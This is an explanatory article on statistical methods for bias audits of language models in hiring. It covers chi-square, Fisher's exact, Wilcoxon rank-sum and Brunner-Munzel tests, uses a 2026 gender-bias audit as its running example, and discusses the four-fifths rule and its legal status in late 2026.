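# Statistical tests for comparing outcome distributions in bias audits of language models

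## What a bias audit collects and what a statistical test asks

A bias audit of a language model is an experiment in which the auditor sends the model the same input many times, changes only the part that signals a person's group (usually a first name or a pronoun), and compares the answers. In hiring, a common setting, the auditor gives the model a résumé under the name Emily, then the identical résumé under the name Jacob, and records whether it recommends hiring, how highly it rates the candidate or what salary it proposes. Since nothing else in the text has changed, a systematic gap between the two sets of answers has to come from the name.

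It is hard to tell whether a difference is systematic because language models can give different answers to the same question. Two sets of answers will almost never match exactly, even if the name in the prompt has no influence. Auditors use statistical tests to judge whether a mismatch is bigger than chance would plausibly produce.

### Where the name swap comes from

Researchers in the United Kingdom were using this design by 1970, sending employers matched written applications. Recent audits of language models copy the version in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), for which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They sent four résumés in response to most ads, two stronger and two weaker, and within each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American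 name and the other a distinctively White name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names.

Names were assigned to résumés at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other. Résumé quality therefore cannot explain the gap. Earlier audits had sent pairs of trained testers to interviews, but training could not make two people identical, and the testers knew what the study was about.

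Running this experiment on a language model costs little. An auditor can also submit one résumé to the same model under fifty different names, and the model will evaluate each version with no memory of the others, which no employer could do.

### One audit in full

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) started with more than 2,000 real, anonymous résumés and kept five in each of 24 job categories, from aviation to teaching, for a total of 120. They then made two sets of names. The first had 25 popular female names and 25 popular male names, which indicate gender implicitly. The second had 25 names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as Jordan and Riley. Each of these appeared in three versions, marked "(she/her)", "(he/him)" and "(they/them)", so that the pronouns made gender explicit.

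Every prompt described the model as a hiring manager filling the job and included one of three questions. Each kind of answer had its own statistical test.

| Question to the model | Form of the answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| With limited spots, "Do you hire this candidate?" | yes or no | chi-square |
| How qualified is the candidate? | whole number from 1 to 10 | Wilcoxon |
| What total annual compensation do you offer? | amount of money | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |

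The prompts came in four wordings: a plain one, one that asked for a reason, one that added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and one that did both. Combining 125 name versions, 120 résumés, three questions and four wordings gives 180,000 prompts, which matches the minimum number of queries per model that Gerszberg and colleagues report. So each combination went to the model about once. A single comparison, such as women's names against men's on the hiring question in its plain wording, uses 25 × 120 = 3,000 answers per side.

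When a model refused a query or gave a reply that the software could not read, the team sent the query again until a usable answer came back. This is a reasonable way to fill a data set, but the final data would not show whether a model refused more often for one gender than for the other.

Salaries needed an extra step, because an offer to a chief executive and an offer to a trainee cannot go into one pile. For each résumé $r$ the team computed the average offer $A_r$ over all names, and a typical spread $\sigma_r$, the square root of the average of the genders' squared standard deviations. They replaced each offer $C$ with

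$$C_{\text{standard}} = \frac{C - A_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

A value of 1 then means an offer one typical spread above the average for that résumé, whatever the job pays.

The audit covered seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B, and Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes. It tested GPT-4 only on the pronoun set, to save money, and Gemini on 119 résumés because Google's content filter blocked one. Overall, the models favored women in hiring and rated them higher, but most offered them less pay. These findings apply to models from 2023 and early 2024. Google retired its model on April 21, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version, and the GPT-3.5 version is scheduled to follow in October.

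Newer models can behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared thirteen models on gender and found that only the one from 2023 favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the others significantly favoured women, and two showed no gap. The audit by Gerszberg and colleagues is still useful for studying method because it used all three tests side by side.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

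A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. As Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a manual page for programmers, explains, the model holds at every moment a list of possible next words, each with a probability, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives word $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the chance of drawing that word at temperature $T$ is

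$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that after reading a résumé a model gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0. It will answer yes 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5, and every time as the temperature approaches zero. Gerszberg and colleagues used temperature 1, so each of their answers is a single random draw from probabilities like these. If the model answers "no" for Emily and "yes" for Jacob on the same résumé, that difference is very little evidence of bias by itself.

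Auditors have handled the randomness in a model's responses in different ways. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) ran each of their 1,680 combinations of prompt and name 100 times. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling randomness but leaves plenty of variation between résumés, so they still needed statistical tests.

Setting the temperature to zero is becoming harder. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer's error report shows a GPT-5 model rejecting any value except the default of 1. Claude 5 Sonnet accepts the request but ignores the value, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This is worse for an auditor than an error message, because the auditor may believe that the answers are repeatable when they are still random draws.

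### Answers and their distributions

A yes-or-no decision is a *binary* output. A rating from 1 to 10 is *ordinal*, which means that 8 is better than 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not mean as much as the step from 9 to 10. A salary is *continuous* in principle because any amount is possible, though models tend to produce round figures.

The choice among these forms affects what an audit can find. A candidate's standing may drop substantially without changing a yes-or-no decision. Salinas and colleagues suspect that an earlier audit missed racial and gender gaps because its binary outcome was too coarse. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) offers some support for the general concern. In that study, scores from 0 to 100 reflected relevant changes in qualifications that yes-or-no shortlisting decisions missed.

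Whatever form the answers take, the auditor gets an *outcome distribution* for each group, meaning how often each possible answer occurs. For ratings and salaries, it often helps to use the *cumulative distribution*, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. In an invented example, two models give men's names the same ten ratings: two 7s, six 8s and two 9s. One model rates women's names exactly one point lower throughout, while the other gives them two 6s, one 7, four 8s, one 9 and two 10s.

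| Share of ratings at or below | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's names | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Women's names, one point lower | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Women's names, more spread out | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 100% |

The model that takes off a point lowers the mean from 8 to 7, which changes the *location* of the distribution, or where its centre lies. The model with the scattered ratings leaves both mean and median at 8 but changes the *shape*, which covers everything apart from the centre, such as spread, skew, tails and the number of peaks. An auditor who compared only averages would report no difference for the second model, although an employer who interviews nobody rated below 10 would see two of the ten women and none of the men.

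A similar pattern appears in real model output. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The factual content barely changed with the name. The evaluative language varied subtly, mostly in the extremes of the distribution, where they warn that conventional fairness audits might miss it.

### How a test reaches a verdict

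A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the test may reject. In a bias audit, this is usually the claim that both groups' answers come from the same distribution. Bertrand and Mullainathan's null hypothesis was that employers call back both groups at equal rates.

Suppose a model would hire 8 of 10 candidates with women's names and 4 of 10 with men's. If names made no difference, one could shuffle the labels "woman" and "man" among the twenty answers without changing anything of substance. In about 17 percent of all such shuffles, the two groups differ by at least four hires in either direction. This percentage is the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. It is too high to rule out luck. With 80 of 100 against 40 of 100, the percentage gap is the same, but the p-value is below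 one in a million.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. People often misread it as the probability that the samples do come from the same distribution. Gerszberg and colleagues describe it this way and build a bias score on it. Calculating the probability that the model treats the genders alike would require not only the model's answers but also an assumption about how likely a model was to be even-handed before any answers were seen.

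By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. The *false positive rate* is how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, and a threshold of 0.05 is meant to hold it at 5 percent. An auditor who runs one test on each of a hundred unbiased hiring models should still expect to flag about five of them.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If a model truly hires 60 percent of women and 55 percent of men, a test comparing 100 independent answers per group will detect the difference only about 10 percent of the time, while one comparing 3,000 per group will detect it about 97 percent of the time. Finding "no significant difference" in a small audit is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

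All three tests in the audit are *non-parametric*, which means they do not assume that the data follow a named distribution such as the normal distribution (the bell curve). Gerszberg and colleagues chose them after a preliminary check indicated that their data were neither normal nor log-normal (a distribution in which the logarithms of the values are normal). Ratings, for example, look more like a single spike than a bell curve if a model answers 8 to nearly everything.

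### Two assumptions that remain

The standard versions of the chi-square, Wilcoxon and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests are non-parametric, but they still assume that the answers are independent of one another, both within each group and between the two groups.

Gerszberg and colleagues sent every query without the context of earlier ones, so no answer could influence the next, but the answers are still not statistically independent. If a strong résumé gets a 9 under the name Emily, it will probably get something close to 9 under Olivia and Hannah too, so 25 such answers carry less information than answers about 25 different applicants. The same 120 résumés also appear in both groups being compared, so the ratings for Emily and for Jacob tend to rise and fall together. Similarity within a group usually makes p-values too small, while similarity across the two groups usually makes them too large.

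Dependence between outcomes matters more in some audits than in others. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their tests treat callbacks as independent, and that the results stayed significant when they allowed for correlation between callbacks from the same employer or for the same first name. Gao and colleagues had four pairs of applications for each job posting, and their broad conclusions held when they adjusted for this.

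### Different, large, unfair

A small p-value supports the claim that two distributions differ. Audits often go on to conclude that the difference is large or unfair, but each of those claims needs separate evidence. Gerszberg and colleagues include this inference in their definition of bias, which counts results as biased when they show a statistically significant difference along gender lines.

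*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that, across five models tested in a Japanese hiring context, candidates with women's names scored 0.162 points higher than identical candidates with men's names, with a p-value below 0.001. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but the p-value doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to change who gets the job. That depends on how close real candidates' scores are to each other. Bertrand and Mullainathan made their gap easier to interpret by converting it into a unit employers understand. They found that a White name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience.

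Deciding whether a gap in outcomes is unfair requires more than statistics. Salinas and colleagues relate their audit to the American legal idea of disparate impact, which covers policies that affect groups differently without a sound justification. In the classic case, a power company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which disproportionately excluded Black employees, and could not show that the diploma was relevant to the work. Salinas and colleagues argue that a gap between names may be bias of this kind, but that establishing this requires examining whether the gap is justified in each context.

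Gao and colleagues take the stricter view that a screener fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it systematically favours either group. For hiring, that seems the stronger position, since the résumés are identical and little remains that could justify a gap. One remaining possibility is that a name signals something besides race or gender, such as social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined this using birth-certificate data on the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate.

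## The chi-square test for yes-or-no decisions

Yes-or-no decisions are the simplest answers to test because each group has just two counts, the yeses and the noes. Karl Pearson's chi-square test, from 1900, compares those counts with the counts expected if both groups had the same chance of a yes.

### From a table of counts to a p-value

A hypothetical audit has 3,000 answers per group, the same size as one comparison in the audit by Gerszberg and colleagues. The model hires 1,500 candidates with women's names (50 percent) and 1,410 with men's names (47 percent).

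Under the null hypothesis, both groups have the same hiring rate. The best estimate of that rate is the pooled rate, 2,910 hires out of 6,000, or 48.5 percent. At that rate, each group would get 1,455 hires and 1,545 rejections. These are the *expected counts*, shown here in brackets beside the observed ones.

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 1,500 (1,455) | 1,500 (1,545) | 3,000 |
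| Men's names | 1,410 (1,455) | 1,590 (1,545) | 3,000 |
| Total | 2,910 | 3,090 | 6,000 |

Every cell misses its expected count by 45. Pearson's statistic combines the four misses, with $O$ for an observed count and $E$ for an expected one:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{45^2}{1455} + \frac{45^2}{1545} + \frac{45^2}{1455} + \frac{45^2}{1545} \approx 5.40$$

Squaring the differences keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Dividing by $E$ scales each one to the expected count, because 45 extra hires would be remarkable if the auditor expected 20 but much less so if the auditor expected 1,455.

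The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a statistic of at least 5.40. It depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are known. This table has one degree of freedom, because the other three cells can be calculated from the totals and the 1,500 women hired. With one degree of freedom, chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 in 5 percent of audits and above 5.40 in about 2 percent. The p-value is therefore about 0.02, but this assumes that the 6,000 answers are independent, and answers about shared résumés are not.

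Many audits report a *two-proportion z-test* instead. It divides the difference between the two rates by the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference when only chance is at work:

$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.47}{\sqrt{0.485 \times 0.515 \times \left(\frac{1}{3000} + \frac{1}{3000}\right)}} \approx 2.32$$

The square of this $z$ is exactly the chi-square statistic, so the two tests always give the same two-sided p-value. (Some software computes the standard error from each group's own rate, which gives 5.41 here instead of 5.40, a negligible difference.) Squaring removes the sign, so a chi-square of 5.40 could also have come from a model that favoured men. The auditor has to check the rates to see which group the model favoured.

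### Why the rate is the whole distribution

The share of yeses, $p$, fully determines the distribution of a set of yes-or-no answers. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean is $p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Two sets of answers with the same mean therefore have the same spread, which is not always true of ratings. An auditor who compares the rates of yes answers has thus compared the entire outcome distributions, though the test cannot recover any detail that the yes-or-no question failed to capture.

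A pooled hiring rate can hide which applicants the model favours. If a model hired only women for nursing jobs and only men for construction jobs, with equal numbers of each, both groups would have a hiring rate of 50 percent and chi-square would be zero. Gerszberg and colleagues pooled their hiring answers because results looked similar for single résumés, for job categories and overall.

### Rates near 0 or 100 percent, and Fisher's exact test

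The chi-square test can easily miss bias in a model that says yes to almost everyone. In the invented audit, a woman's name raises the model's score for "yes", relative to "no", by 0.12, which at temperature 1 raises the hiring rate from 47 to 50 percent. In a model that hires 99 percent of men, the same increase in score would make the rate for women 99.1 percent. With 3,000 independent answers per group, the test detects the difference about 64 percent of the time in the first model and about 7 percent of the time in the second.

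The chi-square test can detect a gap between groups even when hiring rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. A gap of three percentage points, 99 percent against 96, would give a chi-square of 55. But when a model hires almost everyone, a preference of ordinary strength cannot produce a gap that large, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that the model is even-handed. If the model hires everyone, the expected number of rejections is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero.

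Extreme rates can also make the chi-square test inaccurate. The test uses a smooth curve to approximate the behavior of whole-number counts, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are small. A common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5 in every cell. If any cell falls below that, auditors can use *Fisher's exact test* instead.

Fisher's test needs no curve because it counts the possible tables directly. If there are $n_1$ women and $n_2$ men, and the model hires $a$ women and $b$ men, then a random shuffle of the group labels reproduces that table with probability

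$$P = \frac{\binom{n_1}{a}\binom{n_2}{b}}{\binom{n_1+n_2}{a+b}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all tables at least as improbable as the observed one.

For 8 hires out of 10 against 4 out of 10, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 17 percent, the same as shuffling the labels. The plain chi-square test gives 7 percent, which is much too low. *Yates's correction* subtracts 0.5 from the size of each difference between observed and expected counts before squaring it, which raises the chi-square p-value to 17 percent.

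A large audit can need the exact test too. Suppose a model rejects 1 of 3,000 women and 6 of 3,000 men. The expected number of rejections is only 3.5 per group, and the p-value is 0.06 by chi-square but about 0.12 by Fisher's test. Fisher's test assumes that the total number of rejections is fixed in advance, which isn't true in an audit. As a result, it rejects true null hypotheses less often than the nominal 5 percent and misses some real differences.

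### Three groups and job types

The same formula works for larger tables. A table with $r$ groups and $c$ possible answers has $(r-1)(c-1)$ degrees of freedom, so three pronoun groups and a yes-or-no answer give two. The null hypothesis is then that all three groups have the same hiring rate. A small p-value is evidence that at least one group's rate differs, but it does not identify which one.

Here are three invented results, with 3,000 answers per group. The numbers for "she/her" and "he/him" are the same each time.

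| Hires: she/her | Hires: he/him | Hires: they/them | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 7.21 | 0.027 |
| 1,500 | 1,410 | 1,500 | 7.20 | 0.027 |
| 1,500 | 1,410 | 1,455 | 5.40 | 0.067 |

In the top row the model favours women over the other groups, and in the middle row it disfavours men. An auditor who saw only the p-values could not tell these two cases apart. In the bottom row the gap between women and men is significant when tested alone, but the test of all three groups is not significant because the third group falls halfway between them. An auditor who wants to compare women and men has to test that pair separately, and correct for the extra tests if there are several pairs.

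The same method works for answers in unordered categories. Suppose a model recommends one job type to each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It recommends engineering to 260 women and 320 men, teaching to 270 and 230, sales to 230 and 230, and administration to 240 and 220. Chi-square is 10.3 with three degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.016. Engineering contributes 6.2 of the 10.3, which suggests that most of the difference is in engineering recommendations.

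The chi-square test gives the same result whatever order the job types are listed in. This is appropriate for job types, which have no natural order, but it loses information when the outcomes are ratings from 1 to 10, because moving a candidate from 8 to 9 would count as no smaller a change than moving one from 1 to 9.

### The hiring results of the running example

Gerszberg and colleagues report a chi-square p-value for each model and prompt wording. The table gives the p-values for the plain wording and for the wording with the diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) statement, which told the model to evaluate all candidates "in a fair and unbiased way".

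| Model | Names, plain | Names, DEI | Pronouns, plain | Pronouns, DEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.012 | $3\times10^{-21}$ | 0.26 | $4\times10^{-87}$ |
| GPT-4 | not run | not run | 0.0515 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.13 | $1\times10^{-11}$ | 0.047 | $1\times10^{-29}$ |
| Llama 2 13B | $6\times10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{-16}$ | $1\times10^{-10}$ | $4\times10^{-32}$ |
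| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | $1\times10^{-10}$ | 1.0 | $8\times10^{-18}$ |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

With the plain wording, two of six models show a significant difference on names and three of seven on pronouns. With the DEI statement, those counts rise to five of six and six of seven. The number of answers per group stayed the same, so the sharp drop in GPT-3.5's p-values reflects a wider gap relative to chance rather than more data. Asking these models to be fair seems to have made most of them treat the genders less alike.

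The pronoun columns are harder to interpret than the names columns, which involve only two groups. For ratings and salaries, Gerszberg and colleagues report separate p-values for women against men, women against non-binary candidates, and men against non-binary candidates. For hiring, they report a single p-value. Their methods section describes pairwise comparisons, but one value for three groups looks more like an overall test, and they never state which it is. Gemini's p-value of 0.006 may therefore mean that the model favoured women over men, or that it treated "they/them" candidates differently from the other two groups.

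The two p-values of 1.0 are suspicious because they mean that the groups' hiring counts were equal or nearly equal. If Llama 2 7B had been hiring about half of its candidates, the counts for three groups of 3,000 independent answers would match exactly only about once in 8,000 audits. More likely, the model gave nearly every candidate the same answer. When the prompt also asked for a reason, which lowered the hiring rate across the models as a whole, the p-value for Llama 2 7B fell to $10^{-22}$. That would fit a hiring rate that started near 100% (or 0%) and then moved far enough away for a gap between groups to appear.

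The paper charts the baseline hiring rates without giving figures for them. The text gives relative rates instead. Overall, the models were 14.46 percent more likely to hire women than men, which could mean they hired 57 percent of women and 50 percent of men, or 5.7 percent and 5 percent. The gap in percentage points can't be worked out from the p-values alone, because it also depends on the baseline rate. GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.012 on names would correspond to a gap of about 3.2 percentage points if the model hired half of its candidates, and about 1.4 points if it hired 95 percent.

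Reported p-values sometimes limit what the underlying hiring rates could have been. Gerszberg and colleagues report that Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women under one of the modified prompts. If the overall rates had been 30 percent and 10 percent, the p-value would have been around $10^{-83}$, but the smallest one they report for this model is around $10^{-32}$. So if "three times" refers to all résumés together, the rates were at most about 13 percent for women and 4 percent for men. That is still a serious gap, but it means the model rejected nearly everyone.

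### Measuring the size of a gap in rates

Auditors describe the gap between two rates with three main effect sizes. The *rate difference* subtracts one rate from the other, the *rate ratio* divides one rate by the other, and the *odds ratio* divides one group's odds (the number of yeses per no) by the other's. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates for White and African-American names are useful to compare with the invented audit because the rate difference is nearly the same in both.

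| | Invented audit | Callbacks in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | 50% and 47% | 9.65% and 6.45% |
| Rate difference | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Rate ratio, lower to higher | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Odds ratio, higher to lower | 1.13 | 1.55 |

The rate difference means that about three in every hundred applicants get a different result. The rate ratio shows how much that matters to the disadvantaged group, which lost 6 percent of its chances in one case and a third of them in the other. But the ratio depends on which answer the auditor counts. If a model hires 99 percent of women and 95 percent of men, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.96, which looks harmless, although men are rejected at five times the rate of women. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping yes and no only changes it to its reciprocal. However, people tend to read it as a rate ratio, which is a bad approximation unless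 yeses are rare.

The difference and the ratio each need a margin of error. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range built to contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated audits. In the invented audit, it runs from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points for the difference and from 0.89 to 0.99 for the ratio.

### The four-fifths rule and the impact ratio

Four US federal agencies set a threshold for the rate ratio in employment decisions when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

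New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, uses the same fraction and calls it the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

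The four-fifths rule and the significance test can easily give opposite results. The invented audit passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.94, but its p-value of 0.02 is significant. The tiny audit, with 8 hires out of 10 against 4 out of 10, fails the rule with a ratio of 0.50, but its Fisher's p-value of 0.17 is not significant. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

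The 80 percent threshold seems far too lenient as a standard of equal treatment in a name-swap audit. The rule was written for real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so some gap between groups can arise without discrimination. In a name-swap audit the qualifications are identical, yet a model could hire 50 percent of women and 41 percent of men and still pass. A significance test can't replace the threshold, because with enough queries even a trivial gap becomes significant. The ratio and its confidence interval are more informative than the result of either test.

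### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The four-fifths rule appears to be still in force, though the federal government is trying to get rid of it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the legal case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The office concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone, whatever the employer probably intended, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It also acknowledged that the Guidelines are "still in effect today".

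In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick describes the opinion as a significant shift in the government's position that changes neither the statute nor the regulations. On June 24, federal regulatory reviewers extended the approval for collecting data under the Guidelines until June 30, 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

The EEOC then announced that it would rescind the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and planned a separate proposal to end the record-keeping duties. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.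 The EEOC has since sent its rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

Rescinding the federal Guidelines would have a limited effect. The 80 percent threshold has always been guidance about enforcement, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, as the agency notes in its regulatory plan. Employees could still sue over practices with unequal effects, as the National Law Review points out, and states could still enforce their own laws. The Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence for intentional discrimination. New York City's impact ratio would remain because it rests on city law.

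## The Wilcoxon rank-sum test for ratings

Ratings from 1 to 10 have an order, which the chi-square test ignores. Rank tests use that order without assuming that every step on the scale is the same size. Gerszberg and colleagues used a rank test for their ratings but called it only the "Wilcoxon Test", which could mean either of two tests that Frank Wilcoxon introduced in 1945. The *rank-sum test* compares two independent groups of ratings. It is also called the Mann-Whitney U test, after two statisticians who developed an equivalent version in 1947. The *signed-rank test* compares paired ratings, such as the two that one résumé receives under two names.

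Software can add to the confusion. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) describes an add-on for the statistical language R in which one function runs either test, depending on whether the user sets "paired" to true or false. The running example could have used either test, since every résumé appears under every name. Gerszberg and colleagues describe comparing two sets of samples, which sounds more like the rank-sum test but doesn't confirm it.

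### A dozen ratings, step by step

Suppose a model rates six candidates with women's names 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and six with men's names 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. The test pools all twelve ratings and orders them from lowest to highest. Equal ratings each get the average of the places they occupy, so the three 7s, in places 2, 3 and 4, all get rank 3.

| Rating | Women's names | Men's names | Places | Rank of each |
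|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 and 12 | 11.5 |

The women's ranks add up to 3 + 3 × 7.5 + 2 × 11.5 = 48.5. The lowest possible rank sum for six ratings is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, and subtracting this from 48.5 gives the test statistic, $U$ = 27.5.

$U$ is also the number of pairs in which a woman's rating is higher than a man's, with each tie counted as half. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair one woman's rating with one man's, and $U$ is 27.5. Under the null hypothesis, it should be around half the number of pairs, which is 18.

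To judge whether 27.5 is far from 18, the test needs the standard deviation of $U$ under the null hypothesis. With group sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, $N$ ratings in total and $t_j$ ratings tied at value $j$, it is

$$\sigma_U = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{12}\left[(N+1) - \sum_j \frac{t_j^3 - t_j}{N(N-1)}\right]}.$$

The sum corrects for ties, which reduce the variance of the ranks. It lowers the standard deviation from 6.24 to 5.79. This gives $z$ = (27.5 − 18) / 5.79 = 1.64 and, under the normal approximation, a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

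The normal approximation is poor for so few ratings. There are 924 ways to assign the label "woman" to six of the twelve ratings, and 174 of them give a $U$ at least as far from 18 as the observed value, so the exact p-value is 0.19. With thousands of ratings per group the approximation is very good, but software that omits the tie correction will still report p-values that are too large.

### What the test measures

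Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives an estimate of the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random rating from one group exceeds a random rating from the other, with ties counted as half. Here it is 27.5 / 36 = 0.76. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher.

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity AUC. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed it for AI judges that scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.71, meaning a correct solution outscored a wrong one in 71 percent of pairs, with ties again counted as half.

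The rank-sum test can detect a difference between two groups whose medians are equal. Suppose a model gives group A a 7 in 60 percent of cases and an 8 in 40 percent, and gives group B a 7 in 80 percent and an 8 in 20 percent. Both medians are 7. A random member of A scores higher than a random member of B in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent of pairs, lower in 12 percent, and the same in 56 percent. Counting ties as half, the probability of superiority is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60, and with 100 answers per group in exactly these proportions the p-value is 0.002. Textbooks often present the test as a comparison of medians, but *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for researchers, points out that this reading is valid only if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in location.

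Comparisons based on the probability of superiority can also form a cycle. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (Oku, 2026) gives the example of three groups with the values (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second group beats the first in five of nine pairs, the third beats the second in five of nine, and the first beats the third in five of nine. An audit with three pronoun groups could in principle find the same pattern, in which case no group would be favoured overall. Such cycles are probably rare in practice, but auditors can't safely infer the third comparison from the other two.

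### Unequal spreads and the Brunner-Munzel test

The formula for $\sigma_U$ assumes that both groups' ratings come from the same distribution. This is fine if that is the null hypothesis, but many auditors want to test the weaker claim that neither group tends to score higher, meaning that the probability of superiority is 0.5. This claim can be true even if one group's ratings are much more spread out, and then the formula is wrong. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* warns that the test can give a small p-value because of a difference in spread even when the means and medians are equal.

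The earlier invented model that scattered women's ratings around 8 is an example. It gives women's names 6s and 10s as well as the 7s, 8s and 9s that men's names get, and the probability of superiority is exactly 0.5. A woman's 10 is higher than every man's rating and a woman's 6 is lower than every one, so women's ratings tend to move $U$ more than men's do. When the groups are the same size, this difference has little effect, and in large samples the test rejects about 6 percent of the time instead of 5. The rate rises to about 11 percent when there are three times as many men's ratings as women's, because $U$ then depends on relatively few volatile ratings, and it falls to about 2 percent when there are three times as many women's ratings.

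Ammous and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, with a small group drawn from a wide distribution and a group three times as large drawn from a very narrow one with the same centre. The ordinary rank-sum test rejected in about 17 percent of the simulations, and larger samples did not fix this. A corrected version rejected in 5 to 6.4 percent.

Their correction works in much the same way as the *Brunner-Munzel test*, which estimates the uncertainty separately for each group. For every woman's rating, the test finds the share of men's ratings that it beats, with ties as half, and does the same for every man's rating against the women's. If $S_W^2$ and $S_M^2$ are the variances of those shares within each group, $n_W$ and $n_M$ the group sizes, and $\hat\theta$ the observed probability of superiority, the statistic is

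$$\frac{\hat\theta - 0.5}{\sqrt{S_W^2/n_W + S_M^2/n_M}}.$$

The denominator is a standard error that allows the groups to differ in spread or skew, so the auditor can also use it for a confidence interval. For the dozen ratings, the standard error is 0.129, the statistic is 2.05, and the p-value is about 0.07, well below the exact 0.19. The simplest 95 percent interval runs from 0.48 to 1.05, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Oku notes both weaknesses. Because the test tends to reject too often in small samples, he passes on the advice to use a version that shuffles the labels when either group has fewer than about ten members. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale keeps it between 0 and 1, and here gives 0.44 to 0.93.

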